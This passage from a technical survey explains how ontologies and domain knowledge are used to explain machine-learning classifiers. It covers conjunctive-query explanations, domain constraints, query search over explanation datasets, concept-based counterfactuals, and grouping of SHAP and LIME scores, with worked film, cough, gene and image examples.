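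The definition of "best" would solve this problem if the ontology also contained NoStars. "CultMovie and NoStars" covers 42 inputs, including the 21 cult B-movies, and all 42 get a recommendation. It would therefore replace "CultMovie and BMovie" as the best explanation, and the explanation would no longer mention the budget. Preferring general formulas removes irrelevant conditions only when the vocabulary can express the relevant ones separately. Everyday concepts often bundle several conditions, so this problem is probably common.

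### Finding the best explanation

Papi and colleagues give an algorithm that finds every best explanation among the conjunctive queries:

1. Apply the mapping to the input and collect its concepts. For the film with two 10s, these are PubliclyAcclaimed, CriticallyAcclaimed and BMovie.
2. Add every concept that follows from the axioms, in this case CultMovie.
3. Form all subsets of these concepts, and join each subset with "and". This gives the 16 conjunctions.
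4. Keep the formulas whose certain answers all get the same class as the input. Seven remain.
5. Drop each formula whose certain answers are a strict subset of another remaining formula's. "CultMovie and BMovie" is left.

They also prove that the conjunction of all the concepts from step 1 is the narrowest conjunctive query that covers the input. This gives a quick test for whether an explanation exists. If the narrowest query covers an input of another class, every wider one does too, so no explanation exists.

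Step 4 requires checking the formula against the classifier. A program can translate the formula back into features, so that "CultMovie and BMovie" becomes "public rating = 10 or critic rating = 10, and low budget = yes, and famous cast = no". It then looks for an input that meets this condition but gets the other class. Papi and colleagues prove that checking a weak explanation is coNP-complete. A counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but no known algorithm can always determine quickly whether one exists. Cooper and Amgoud note that checking a sufficient explanation over features is also coNP-complete, so the ontology doesn't move the check into a harder complexity class.

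A more serious problem is the number of subsets, which exceeds a billion for an input with 30 concepts. Papi and colleagues call the algorithm "naive". Removing one concept at a time, as in the procedure for features, would be much faster, but it can miss the best explanation. If this procedure removes CultMovie first and CriticallyAcclaimed next, it stops at "PubliclyAcclaimed and BMovie", which covers 11 inputs instead of 21.

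Papi and colleagues don't determine how hard it is to recognise a best explanation. Cooper and Amgoud did so for a very similar definition over features, where an explanation is best if no other sufficient explanation applies to strictly more of the possible inputs. They showed that the problem is complete for the class Π₂ᵖ, which most computer scientists believe is harder than coNP. A program has to rule out every more general candidate, and finding a counterexample to just one is already a hard search.

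Cooper and Amgoud get around this by checking explanations only against a sample of inputs, which takes a manageable amount of time even for a classifier whose workings are unknown. However, the explanations then hold only for the sample and can contradict each other outside it. Suppose a classifier calls a mouse a mammal "because it milks its young" and an eagle a non-mammal "because it lays eggs". Both explanations may hold throughout the sample, but they contradict each other for a platypus, which does both. Formulas over an ontology could also be checked against a sample, but they would lose the proof that made them attractive.

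Papi and colleagues prove their results for a restricted setting:

- Each feature must have finitely many possible values, so a continuous rating scale is not allowed.
- The ontology must be in DL-Lite, a family of simple languages designed to make queries over data fast. It can express "every film has a director" and "no documentary is a B-movie". It has no axiom for "every low-budget film without a famous cast is a B-movie", which is why that condition is in the mapping.
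- A mapping rule may assign a concept to a film, or state that the film has some director, but it may not name the director.
- Explanations must be conjunctive queries.

They report no experiments, so the film is their only worked case.

*Semantic Explanations and Reasoning for Machine Learning Models*, a 2025 research plan by Papi, proposes to lift some of these restrictions. The most pressing extension is to allow constants, such as a particular year or person, which she considers a fundamental requirement for expressing meaningful domain knowledge. This would require rebuilding the framework in a logic that separates values from the objects to classify. Papi also wants to study other definitions of an explanation and "exact" mappings, in which a film falls under a concept only if it meets the rule's condition. A film with a public rating of 6 would then certainly not be publicly acclaimed,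 and formulas could use "not". Exact mappings would not solve the film recommender's problem, though, because the low-budget films with two 6s and two 0s would still fall under the same concepts.

### Who writes the mapping

Someone who knows both the domain and the features has to write the mapping. This is easy for ratings and budgets, and feasible for billing codes or standardised measurements, which are obscure to the reader but documented somewhere. But nobody can say which values of a learned feature like "component 17" make a film a B-movie. Papi and colleagues motivate their framework with features that mean little by themselves, yet whoever writes a mapping rule has to use those same features to specify when a concept applies. A hand-written mapping is therefore least useful for learned features, which readers most need translated.

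The proof that an explanation is correct also depends on the mapping. If the mapping's author writes "Blockbuster" where the rule should have "BMovie", the algorithm still runs as before and outputs the explanation that the system recommends the film because it is a cult blockbuster. This is formally correct, because the logic treats concept names as arbitrary symbols. The proof guarantees that every film that meets the rule's condition gets the same class, but not that the rule matches the meaning of the concept name.

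Smaller errors can change an explanation without making it look odd. Suppose the author sets the threshold for public acclaim at a rating of 8 instead of 10. A B-movie with an 8 from the public and a 0 from the critics then counts as a cult movie, but the recommender rejects it because its average is only 4. "CultMovie and BMovie" therefore no longer works as an explanation, and "CriticallyAcclaimed and BMovie" becomes the best one. This is still correct, but a viewer might conclude that the public's opinion doesn't count.

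It is also not always clear what counts as an error. Most people think of a cult movie as one with a small but devoted following, but under the ontology, any film with a perfect score from the critics is one. Readers who know the usual meaning may misunderstand the explanation, and those who know nothing about films may not notice the discrepancy.

A contradiction causes more damage but is easier to spot. Suppose someone adds the axiom that no publicly acclaimed film is a B-movie. The mapping makes the film with two 10s both, so no model remains. Every film is then a certain answer to every formula, because there is no model in which the film fails to satisfy the formula. Formulas can therefore no longer separate recommended from rejected films, so one contradictory input leaves all the others without explanations. Such faults are very hard to find by hand in large database projects, where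 a mapping can have hundreds of rules.

### Trained classifiers in place of rules

If nobody can write a rule for a concept, a developer could train a classifier to recognise it. Papi points out that this fits the framework. For instance, the left side of a mapping rule can contain a linear classifier's weighted sum and threshold.

*Foundations of Formal Reasoning over Knowledge Bases Combining Symbolic and Sub-Symbolic Knowledge* (Cima, Console and Papi, 2026) develops this idea by giving every concept in the ontology its own trained classifier, and every relation a classifier for pairs. A hospital might have one classifier for pregnant patients, another for male patients, and a third that decides whether one patient can donate blood to another. These classifiers are exact mappings, so a patient counts as pregnant if and only if the classifier's output is positive. The axioms therefore only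 test whether the classifiers' outputs are compatible, and no longer add concepts to an input.

Trained classifiers sometimes contradict the ontology, for example by labelling the same patient as both pregnant and male. To keep such a contradiction from affecting everything else, Cima and colleagues discard the input, assuming that no real patient has those feature values. They discard as few inputs as possible, but sometimes none are left. In one of their examples, five classifiers sort university staff by two yes/no features, and the labels for each of the four possible inputs violate some axiom. Cima and colleagues also assume that the ontology is free of errors, so they always resolve a conflict by discarding an input, never by changing an axiom.

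This work is meant to answer queries about what a set of classifiers has learned, not to explain decisions. Even with a fixed ontology and query, answering can be extremely hard (coNExpTime-complete), but it becomes NP-complete if the axioms involve only concepts and no relations. Papi's *Integrating and Reasoning with Data-Induced Information* describes early experiments from 2026, in which a version that supports relations could handle datasets of moderate size and the simpler version could handle considerably larger ones. Planned work includes combining existing classifiers into new ones and taking account of probabilities, but does not include explanations.

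Trained concept classifiers could extend ontology-based explanations to learned features, but they would weaken the guarantee. A proof could still show that the recommender suggests every film that both the CultMovie and BMovie classifiers accept, but the classifiers might accept some films that aren't cult B-movies.

### Domain knowledge as constraints on the features

Domain knowledge can also improve explanations without changing their vocabulary. *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2022) keeps the input features but excludes impossible inputs. If doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, the explanation "the patient received A and did not receive B" can be shortened to "the patient received A". An ordinary sufficient explanation would include the condition about B, because it must also hold for imaginary patients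 who received both drugs.

To account for the constraints, a program checks whether every input that meets a condition either gets the class in question or is impossible. The ordinary check does not exempt impossible inputs. Existing algorithms can run the modified check. Gorji and Rubin prove that for each ordinary sufficient explanation there is one under the constraints that is at least as general, so adding constraints never makes the shortest explanation longer.

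They illustrate this with a company that invites graduates to interviews based on four courses: logic, knowledge representation, probability and artificial intelligence. The decision for a student who took all four has two ordinary sufficient explanations, "logic and knowledge representation" and "knowledge representation and probability". Once the program takes the university's prerequisites into account, "knowledge representation" is enough by itself.

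Gorji and Rubin also tested the method on a decision tree that predicts how patients recover from a head injury. The constraints came from one-hot encoding. For example, exactly one of the seven yes/no features for age is true. Most inputs already had an explanation of one or two parts. Among the 5,440 of 109,120 inputs that did not, applying the constraints reduced the share whose shortest explanation had five parts from 44% to 7%.

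Constraints can also make explanations stranger. Another decision tree learned to recognise finished games of noughts and crosses that X had won. On one board, X filled the top row and O held the two bottom corners. Given the rules of the game, one sufficient explanation was that three particular squares were empty and O held the bottom right corner. This is correct, because O could not have a line of three on any board that fits this description, and a draw would have filled the board. But anyone looking at the board would say that X won because of the top row, which the explanation doesn't mention.

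Cooper and Amgoud call such explanations "superfluous", and the film recommender can have them even without an ontology. Suppose that no low-budget film can afford a famous cast. Then "Public rating = 10 and low budget = yes" is a sufficient explanation, because a low budget guarantees that the cast is not famous. Superfluous explanations can also be very numerous. In one of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, a classifier uses a single feature, which is 1 exactly when at least about half of the others are 1. With 21 features, one input has 184,757 minimal explanations, and only one of them includes the feature that the classifier uses.

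They solve this by keeping only the most general explanations. "Public rating = 10 and famous cast = no" covers 22 possible inputs. Adding the low budget reduces that to 11, so they leave the budget out. The same preference removed the B-movie formula once the vocabulary included NoStars. This remedy is more reliable with features, because the condition the classifier uses is always available, whereas an ontology may have no word for it.

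One drawback of generality is that a more general explanation can be longer. For one head-injury patient, Gorji and Rubin found two explanations with the same conditions on motor response and pupils. The first also included the condition that the patient was in age group 1, and the second that the patient was in neither group 6 nor group 7. The second is longer but covers more patients, so it would be the better explanation under Cooper and Amgoud's definition. Gorji and Rubin see no basis for choosing between the two and report both.

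Coverage also cannot distinguish between two conditions that always occur together. Under the correlation that gave the budget a high SHAP score, "low budget = yes" and "famous cast = no" cover exactly the same possible inputs. Cooper and Amgoud keep one explanation from each such pair but do not specify which, so the one they keep may well be the budget. The recommender would make the same predictions on all possible films whichever condition it used, so finding out which one it uses would require looking inside it or testing it on an impossible film.

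Someone has to supply the constraints, just as someone has to write a mapping. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) extracts them from data. In its census example, everyone whose relationship is "husband" is married, so an explanation that includes "husband" can leave out marital status. The program accepts only rules that hold without exception in the data. Such a rule can still be a coincidence, and an explanation that relies on it may not hold for the next person. Yu and colleagues therefore report which rules each explanation used, so a person can judge whether the rules make sense.

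The same could be done for mappings and ontologies with little effort. A viewer would see, next to "CultMovie and BMovie", that a perfect rating makes a film a cult movie and that a B-movie has a low budget and no famous cast. A film fan could object to the definition of a cult movie, and a developer would notice a "Blockbuster" in the wrong place. The list would also show how the budget came to be in the explanation, but it would not show that the recommender ignores the budget.

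## Describing a classifier's decisions with queries over domain knowledge

Nobody can write mapping rules for a learned feature, but people can often describe the inputs. A doctor who listens to a recording can recognise a dry cough without knowing which numbers a classifier computes from the sound. This suggests a second way to use an ontology. People describe a collection of examples in its terms, the classifier runs on the same examples, and a program searches for a query that picks out the ones the classifier accepted. The query is a global explanation of the classifier.

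### Five students and three queries

Croce and colleagues apply this idea to organisations that already have an ontology and a mapping for their databases. The mapping connects the ontology to the organisation's tables, not to the classifier's inputs, so the classifier can use any features at all. It could even be a person. Their example is a database of five students:

| Student | Subject | University | City | Decision |
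|---|---|---|---|---|
| A10 | Maths | TV | Rome | Accepted |
| B80 | Maths | Sap | Rome | Accepted |
| C12 | Science | Norm | Not recorded | Accepted |
| D50 | Science | TV | Rome | Accepted |
| E25 | Maths | Pol | Milan | Rejected |

The ontology has one axiom, which is that anyone who studies a subject likes it.

A program first has to select the facts in the database that are relevant to a student. Croce and colleagues start with the facts that mention the student, such as an enrolment. A radius of 1 adds every fact that shares a name with one of these, such as the city of the student's university. A radius of 2 adds the facts that share a name with those, and so on. Croce and colleagues use a radius of 1 here.

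Ideally, a query would cover the four accepted students and leave out E25, but no conjunctive query does. A10 and C12 have different subjects and universities, and C12's university has no recorded city, so any query that covers both is general enough to cover E25 too. Croce and colleagues therefore compare three queries that fit imperfectly:

- Rome: a university in Rome teaches a subject that the student studies.
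- Maths: the student studies maths.
- Science: the student likes science.

Each query gets a score from 0 to 1 on each of three criteria: the share of accepted students it covers, the share of rejected students it leaves out, and 1 divided by its number of conditions, so queries with fewer conditions score higher. The overall score is a weighted average of the three.

| Query | Accepted covered | Rejected left out | Brevity | Score, equal weights | Score, coverage × 3 |
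|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 3/4 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Maths | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Science | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

(Croce and colleagues print 0.333 for the Maths query under equal weights, but their own criteria give 0.5. The ranking is the same either way.)

With equal weights, the Science query scores best. If coverage of the accepted students counts three times as much as each of the other criteria, the Rome query scores best. The order switches at a weight of about 2.7, and the classifier doesn't determine whether the weight should be above or below that. So from the same five decisions, someone who cares about brevity will learn that the classifier favours science students, while someone who cares about coverage will learn that it favours Rome.

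Two queries can also tie for best. "The student studies science" covers the same students as "the student likes science" and is just as short, but they give quite different impressions. The database contains nothing about what students like except what follows from their enrolments by the axiom.

The radius also affects what a query covers. The mapping splits each enrolment into two facts, who studies the subject and where it is offered, so the Rome query doesn't require the student to attend a university in Rome. By Croce and colleagues' definition, a radius of 2 would include the other maths students' enrolments and the location of their universities, and the query would then also cover E25.

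Allowing "or" would give a perfect fit, since every accepted student satisfies the Rome query or the Science query and no rejected student satisfies either. But a query with enough alternatives can fit almost any set of decisions, so Croce and colleagues suggest another criterion that favours fewer alternatives. They describe their work as preliminary, and it includes neither an algorithm for finding good queries nor a test on a real classifier.

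### Rules about coughs

In *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries*, Liartis, Dervakos and colleagues start from an "explanation dataset", a collection of examples that the classifier can process, each described in the terms of an ontology. They illustrate this with a classifier that predicts from a recording of a cough whether the patient should seek medical advice. Doctors describe the patients, and the medical ontology SNOMED CT supplies the axioms that dry coughs and loose coughs are coughs, and that coughs and dyspnoea (shortness of breath) are lung findings.

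Patient 1 has a sore throat and patient 2 has dyspnoea, and the classifier advises neither to see a doctor. It does advise patients 3, 4 and 5 to see one. All three have a sore throat, which comes with dyspnoea in patient 3, a dry cough in patient 4 and a loose cough in patient 5. An if-then rule for "seek advice" is a query with the class attached, so the same kind of search can find it. Four candidates are:

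| Seek advice if the patient has | Precision | Recall | Degree | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a sore throat and a lung finding | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| a cough | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | none |
| a sore throat | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | patient 1 |
| dyspnoea | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | patient 2 |

Precision is the share of patients covered by the rule who got the advice. Recall is the share of patients given the advice who are covered by the rule. Degree, which combines the two, is the number of patients in both groups divided by the number in at least one.

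Liartis and colleagues call a rule "correct" if it has no exceptions in the explanation dataset. This requirement is much weaker than that of Papi and colleagues, which covers every possible input. Suppose all the B-movies in an explanation dataset had good ratings. "If it is a B-movie, recommend it" would then be a correct rule, even though the film recommender rejects B-movies with poor ratings.

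The cough example has the same weakness. The three patients who got the advice are also the only ones with two symptoms, so the rule "at least two symptoms" fits the five predictions as well as the first rule does. The two rules would give different results for a patient with a cough and dyspnoea but no sore throat, but the dataset has no such patient. The search could not have found the "at least two symptoms" rule anyway, because a conjunctive query of this kind cannot require two symptoms to be different.

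### Merging descriptions into a rule

The number of possible queries can be infinite, so the program doesn't go through them all. It builds queries from the accepted examples:

1. For each accepted example, write down everything that follows from its description and the axioms. Patient 4 has a sore throat and a dry cough, which is also a cough and a lung finding.
2. Find the two most similar descriptions, by counting what each contains that has no match in the other.
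3. Replace them with one description that fits both, and save it as a candidate rule.
4. Repeat until only one description is left.

Patients 4 and 5 are the most similar pair, and merging them gives "a sore throat and a cough". Merging this with patient 3 gives "a sore throat and a lung finding". The second merge depends on the axioms, because a program can't infer from the words "cough" and "dyspnoea" alone that they have something in common.

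The merged description is a "least common subsumer", the most specific query that is at least as general as both originals. Any query that covers all the accepted examples must be at least as general as the final description, so it covers everything the final description covers. The final description therefore has the fewest exceptions of any query that covers all the accepted examples, and it has none if some conjunctive query picks out exactly those examples.

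The guarantee requires a lot of computation. To merge two pictures, the program pairs every object in one with every object in the other, so two pictures with 20 objects each can produce a description with 400 objects, most of them redundant. Removing all the redundancy is a coNP-complete problem, so Liartis and colleagues use a quick check that removes some of it. If the descriptions still grow too large, the program can either discard those above a size limit or match each object with at most one object in the other picture, but both shortcuts lose the guarantee.

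Another restriction is that the program must add everything the axioms imply before it starts merging, and with some ontologies this never ends. For instance, if every person has a parent who is also a person, there is always another ancestor to add. Liartis and colleagues note that this can happen even in DL-Lite, which Papi and colleagues use.

### Recovering a known flaw

The best test of the method used a classifier with a known flaw. CLEVR-Hans3 is a set of computer-generated pictures of geometric objects in three classes. A picture belongs to class 1 if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always grey in the training pictures but can be any colour in the test pictures. A neural network trained on the training pictures recognised only 118 of the 750 test pictures in class 1.

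Liartis and colleagues ran their program on the 125 test pictures that the network had put in class 1, rightly or wrongly. The best correct rule required a large grey cube, a large cylinder and a large metal object, and covered 83 of them. When they removed the metal object condition by hand, the rule covered 93 pictures and still had no exceptions. When they instead removed the colour grey, it covered 108, but also 547 pictures that the network had put in other classes. The colour was needed, but the metal object was in the rule only because the 83 pictures all happened to contain one. Merging keeps whatever the examples share, so it tends to produce unnecessary conditions like this.

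The best-fitting rule for class 3 is the true definition of that class, a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere. Its two exceptions were also informative, because both pictures contained a large grey cube.

An earlier version of the method, which searches through queries up to a certain size instead of merging descriptions, comes from Dervakos, Menis-Mastromichalakis and colleagues (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations of Machine Learning Classifiers using Knowledge Graphs*. They compared it on CLEVR-Hans3 with two programs that extract rules from tables:

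| Method | Agreement with the network | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Queries over the ontology | 85% | 4 |
| Skope-Rules | 77% | 20 |
| RuleMatrix | 58% | 42 |

Much of this advantage probably comes from the format of the data. The table describes each picture in one long row with separate columns for each object, so it takes many rules to express "contains a large grey cube", which a query can express directly. The advantage disappears when a table suits the data. Liartis and colleagues also explained a classifier of edible and poisonous mushrooms, using its 22 ordinary features as the vocabulary. With 4,000 examples, their rules and RuleMatrix's both agreed with the classifier on every mushroom in a separate test set, but their rules had about 14 conditions each, while RuleMatrix's had between one and two.

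### The choice of examples

Dervakos and colleagues also tested how many examples the method needs, using the true classes of the CLEVR-Hans3 pictures in place of a classifier's output. With 600 or more pictures, it recovered all three class definitions. With 40, it recovered two and missed one detail of the third, but a hand-picked set of 43 was enough for all three. The most useful pictures seem to be near misses, which have similar descriptions but belong to different classes. Near misses are easy to find for someone who knows the class definitions, as the researchers did, but much harder to find when the classifier's behaviour is unknown.

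The descriptions matter as much as the examples. In another experiment, Dervakos and colleagues explained three image classifiers with 100 photographs from Visual Genome, a collection in which people have labelled the objects and the relations between them. The ontology was the hierarchy of WordNet, a dictionary that arranges word meanings from general to specific. One correct rule was that a photograph with a nose, an ear and a plant shows a wild animal. The oddness of this rule probably comes from inconsistent labelling rather than from the classifier, because the annotators had labelled noses and ears in only some of the photographs.

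The same experiment shows what an ontology can add. One network classified a photograph as "domestic" if it contained an animal wearing an artefact. This rule covers a dog in a collar and a cat in a bow tie, and it covered more of the photographs than the narrower rule "an animal and a collar". A plain list of concepts could not have produced it, because the rule needs both the relation "wears" and the axioms that make collars and bow ties artefacts.

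### Surfboards and giraffes

The same network classified every image in the dataset that contained a surfboard as "aquatic animal". Dervakos and colleagues suspect that it was responding to the sea around the surfboard. If every surfboard in the dataset is at sea, no query can distinguish a response to the surfboard from a response to the sea. That would require a photograph of a surfboard on land. Liartis and colleagues give a medical example of the same problem, in which every patient with a sore throat also happens to have a short recording.

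They ran into this problem themselves with a scene classifier. They chose two classes that it often confused, "desert road" and "desert sand", and collected the 273 Visual Genome photographs that it had assigned to either one. The best-fitting rule for "desert road" was that the photograph contains an animal (precision 0.72, recall 0.84), and one correct rule mentioned a giraffe. The classifier mostly assigned photographs that contained a road together with a vehicle or other man-made device to "desert sand" (precision 0.92, recall 0.56).

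To check these rules, Liartis and colleagues used a method that marks the pixels that contributed most to the network's decision. In several photographs it marked the giraffes or the vehicles. In another, the network seemed to respond mostly to dry grass. They suspect that some training photographs were mislabeled, with desert vegetation labeled "desert road" and desert roads labeled "desert sand". In that case, the giraffes may matter little beyond appearing near the vegetation. Still, the rules had helped reveal a real problem, and reading a few of them took less work than inspecting hundreds of marked photographs.

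These rules are also narrower than they appear, because the dataset contained only photographs from the two desert classes. The precision of 0.72 applies to a choice between those two. The classifier has 365 classes, and the rule does not imply that it classifies most photographs of animals as "desert road".

A rule can also fit by coincidence, and this becomes more likely as the vocabulary grows. The desert experiment had 1,155 concepts and 226 relations for 273 photographs. Liartis and colleagues compare such coincidental fits to overfitting, where a model matches its training data but fails on new data. Testing the rules on examples that the search did not use would help guard against them, but they did this only for the mushrooms.

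Sometimes the vocabulary is instead too poor for any good rule. In an experiment on handwritten digits, a program described each image as a set of intersecting lines. The best correct rule for the digit 1 covered only 2 of the 30 images that the classifier had labelled as a 1. A 1 is often just a vertical line in the middle, which can also be part of other digits, and a conjunctive query cannot require that there are no other lines. The method leaves out negation partly on purpose, so that it never treats a missing fact as false. If a patient's description doesn't mention dyspnoea, the doctor may have overlooked it.

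Liartis and colleagues admit that they have no formal guarantee that a classifier uses the concepts in the rules their method produces. They mention that another researcher would call such rules a "summary of predictions", and they keep the word "explanation" mainly because it is customary. But the method works on any classifier one can run, even if its owner keeps its workings secret.

### The smallest change of concepts

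*Choose your Data Wisely* (2023) uses explanation datasets to produce counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to an input that changes its class. From such an explanation, a person can see what would have to be different for them to get a different decision, which a rule for a whole class doesn't show. The usual definition of "smallest" works poorly for pictures, because changing a few pixels can alter the class in a way people can't see, which explains nothing to them. The method therefore measures the size of a change by the concepts that differ.

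Suppose a classifier labels a picture "forest" and we want to know why it did not choose "bedroom". The program looks through the pictures in the explanation dataset that the classifier labels "bedroom" and finds the one whose description it can reach by editing the first picture's description the least. An edit adds a concept, removes one or replaces one with another. The size of a replacement is the distance between the two concepts in the ontology's hierarchy, so turning a cat into a dog is a smaller edit than turning it into an ant. The explanation consists of the edits and the picture they lead to.

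Both pictures are real, and the classifier puts them in different classes, but nobody edits the forest picture and runs the classifier on the result. The two pictures also differ in ways that their descriptions leave out, such as lighting, and any of these could be the reason for the different class. The edits are therefore a smallest difference between descriptions, which is weaker than a proven contrastive explanation over features.

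This method's descriptions are sets of concepts, which can be too crude. Dimitriou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024), in *Structure Your Data*, point out that a picture of one cyclist and a picture of dozens can have the same set. The set can also be the same whether a rider is wearing a helmet or has one on the bike, although a classifier of safe and unsafe riding should distinguish these cases. The paper instead describes each picture as a graph, with objects as nodes and relations as edges, so an edit can add "wearing" between the man and the helmet.

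Finding the fewest edits between two graphs is NP-hard, and the program would have to do it for every candidate picture. Dimitriou and colleagues instead compute the distance for a sample of pairs and train a neural network to place similar graphs close together. The program then finds the nearest graph from the other class and computes the edits only for that graph. On photographs of birds, this method averaged 10.5 edits, compared with 11.7 for the method with sets and 13.1 for a method that uses the classifier's internals and exchanges regions of the image.

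This comparison somewhat favours the graph method, because it counts edits to graphs and only that method tries to minimise them. But student volunteers also preferred the method's counterfactuals in most cases, and some learned to predict the classifier's output from the graphs and edits without seeing any pictures. A more serious concern is that the program often doesn't find the smallest edits. When Dimitriou and colleagues checked its choices by calculating the distances directly, it had picked the closest bird only 19% of the time.

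## Moving feature attributions and surrogate trees up to domain terms

To search for queries, someone first has to describe a whole collection of examples in an ontology's terms. Many developers already have a simpler explanation, such as a list of SHAP scores or a surrogate tree, and would rather keep it and change only its terms. They can replace the features in a finished explanation with more general terms, make the explainer prefer features that people are likely to understand, or compute new scores for readable variables that the classifier never received.

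### From genes to biological processes

A classifier of tumours may take the activity of thousands of genes as its input. SHAP then returns a list of gene names, and even a biologist would have to look many of them up. Stepišnik Perdih, Lavrač and Škrlj (2021), in *Semantic Reasoning from Model-Agnostic Explanations*, replace the genes with terms from the Gene Ontology, a hierarchy of about 44,700 terms for what genes do. Their program, ReEx (Reasoning with Explanations), works as follows:

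1. Keep the genes that carry the most information about the class (100 or 5,000 of them in the experiments).
2. Train the classifier on nine tenths of the samples and compute SHAP scores for the rest. Repeat this ten times, so that every sample gets scores.
3. For each class, average each gene's scores over the samples that the classifier got right.
4. Lower a threshold until at least ten genes per class score above it.
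5. Look up the terms that the ontology lists for these genes.
6. Replace the terms with more general ones until a stopping rule applies.

Because step 3 averages, the result explains a class rather than a single decision, and it leaves out the classifier's mistakes. Step 5 adds many terms. A gene has nearly 15 on average, so ten genes bring in about 150, although the classifier received only one number per gene, which doesn't indicate which of the gene's functions matters.

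The stopping rule keeps the classes apart. ReEx rejects a more general term for one class if it covers more than a set share of the other classes' starting terms. In a simplified example, the limit is zero, tumour type A starts with "DNA repair" and "DNA replication", and type B starts with "fatty acid oxidation". In the first round, A's terms become "DNA metabolism" and B's becomes "lipid metabolism". The next step up for both is "metabolism", but this covers terms from both types, so ReEx stops.

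This version of the algorithm, Selective staircase, moved type B up to "lipid metabolism" based on a single term. The other version, Ancestry, is more conservative. It picks two terms of the same class at random and looks for their lowest common ancestor, so it would merge A's two terms but leave B's single term unchanged.

Neither version queries the classifier again after step 2. If type B had started with "cell adhesion" instead, Selective staircase would have moved type A all the way up to "metabolism", even though A's genes and their scores were unchanged. How general one class's explanation becomes therefore depends on the other classes' terms.

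Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues tested ReEx with three kinds of classifier on nine datasets of gene activity, each with 32 to 801 samples and three to five classes. They measured success with GenQ, which is 1 minus the ratio of the terms' average information content to the highest information content in the ontology. The information content of a term is −log(p), where p is the probability that a gene has the term, so it is higher for rarer terms. Ancestry consistently got a higher GenQ than directly looking up the genes' terms, while selective staircase did so less reliably. Both produced far fewer terms than the look-up.

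GenQ measures only how general the terms are, which is what ReEx is designed to increase. A term that applied to every gene would get a perfect score of 1 but explain nothing. The experiments therefore show that ReEx generalises, but not that its explanations are faithful or that biologists understand them better.

The published example is about subtypes of breast cancer. The explanation for subtype 2 consists of five terms, including "ATP binding", "neutrophil degranulation" and one about the sense of smell. Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues think that an expert could verify such explanations within seconds, but they didn't ask any experts to try. The smell term has no obvious connection to breast cancer. The classifier may have picked up a coincidence in the data, or the gene may have another function that matters more. "Protein homodimerization activity" appears under both subtype 1 and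 subtype 2, so it can't distinguish them by itself.

### What a general term hides

A general term can cover features that pushed the decision in opposite directions. Here is an invented example with three genes and two terms:

| Gene | General term | Score for "subtype 1" |
|---|---|---|
| A | Immune response | +0.30 |
| B | Immune response | −0.28 |
| C | Cell division | +0.10 |

If a program adds up the scores under each term, immune response gets +0.02 and cell division gets +0.10. The scores of the two most influential genes almost cancel out, so a reader would conclude that the immune response hardly mattered. If the program ignores the signs, immune response gets 0.58 and cell division 0.10. The ranking then reflects how much the classifier used the genes, but not the direction of their effect. A reader will probably assume that a strong immune response points to subtype 1, which is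 true of gene A but not gene B.

ReEx's experiments used absolute scores, so its explanations don't show the direction of a term's effect. For example, "neutrophil degranulation" is part of the explanation for subtype 2, but the reader can't tell whether more of it makes subtype 2 more or less likely.

A general term also covers features that the classifier ignores. The explanation "immune response" may be based on two of the many genes that the ontology lists under that term, and a doctor might reasonably expect the others to affect the classification too. The term "B-movie" was misleading about the film's budget in the same way. Showing the genes and their signed scores under each term would prevent both misunderstandings, but the reader would then have to read gene names again.

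### Scoring a group as one feature

Another option is to form the groups before computing the scores, which can give different results. In the film example, SHAP gave each rating a score of 5/33, so adding them afterwards gives 10/33, or about 0.30. Suppose we instead treat the two ratings as one feature called "reception", which SHAP reveals all at once. Revealing reception first raises the average output from 3/11 to 1/2, and revealing it after the cast raises it from 6/11 to 1. Its score is the average of these two increases, 15/44 or about 0.34. The cast's score falls from 0.42 to 0.39, even though the recommender and the film are unchanged.

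A group's score calculated this way measures how much the output changes when the whole group becomes known. Positive and negative effects within the group can still cancel out.

*Ontology-based Interpretable Machine Learning for Textual Data* (Lai, Phan and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to LIME's random deletion of words. Its method, OnML, deletes related words together. Two words form a pair if the ontology links their concepts and they are close to each other in the same sentence. In the first sentence of one example, a woman uses orange juice but dislikes weed. In the second, she is aware that smoke leads to addiction and headache. OnML pairs "smoke" with "addiction" and with "headache". "Uses" and "weed" are too far apart to form a pair, which is fortunate because the sentence does not mean that she uses weed.

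OnML then combines the pairs with phrases that begin with words like "not" or "illegal", and with subject–verb–object phrases from a program called OLLIE. The result is a readable piece of the original text, such as "a letter in saying loss mitigation application denied for not sending information" for a complaint about a mortgage. Some of these words are included for grammar, so a reader can't assume that each one influenced the classifier.

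Lai and colleagues deleted the top explanation from each of 300 tweets about drug abuse and reran the classifier. Its accuracy fell by 25.5 percentage points with OnML's explanations, compared with 15.0 for LIME's and 15.5 for OLLIE's. The comparison with LIME is a little unfair, because OnML ranks its explanations partly by how much the output changes when it deletes them, which is almost the same as the test. But OLLIE's phrases got the same ranking and did barely better than LIME's words, so OnML's choice of phrases must have helped too. Crowd workers who saw the explanations side by side also preferred OnML's.

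OnML uses its ontology only to group words, and every word of the explanation still comes from the text. This works for tweets because words are already readable. It wouldn't help with pixels or learned features.

For pictures, the quality of the groups matters a great deal. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) compares SHAP scores for single pixels, grid squares, patches of similar colour, and regions meant to follow the objects in the picture. Grid squares cut across outlines. Patches of similar colour can split one object or join parts of two, which scatters or dilutes the scores. The regions that followed objects gave the clearest heat maps, judged by eye on sample pictures, but a clear heat map may not be faithful to the classifier.

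### Terms taken from other patients

*Semantic Explanations of Predictions* (Lécué and Wu, 2018) builds explanations from training examples instead of scores. The method selects examples near the input and near the boundary between the classes, translates their feature values into concepts, and uses an ontology to find more general concepts that several of the examples share. It does this separately for the class the classifier chose and the other class, then removes concepts typical of both from the explanation.

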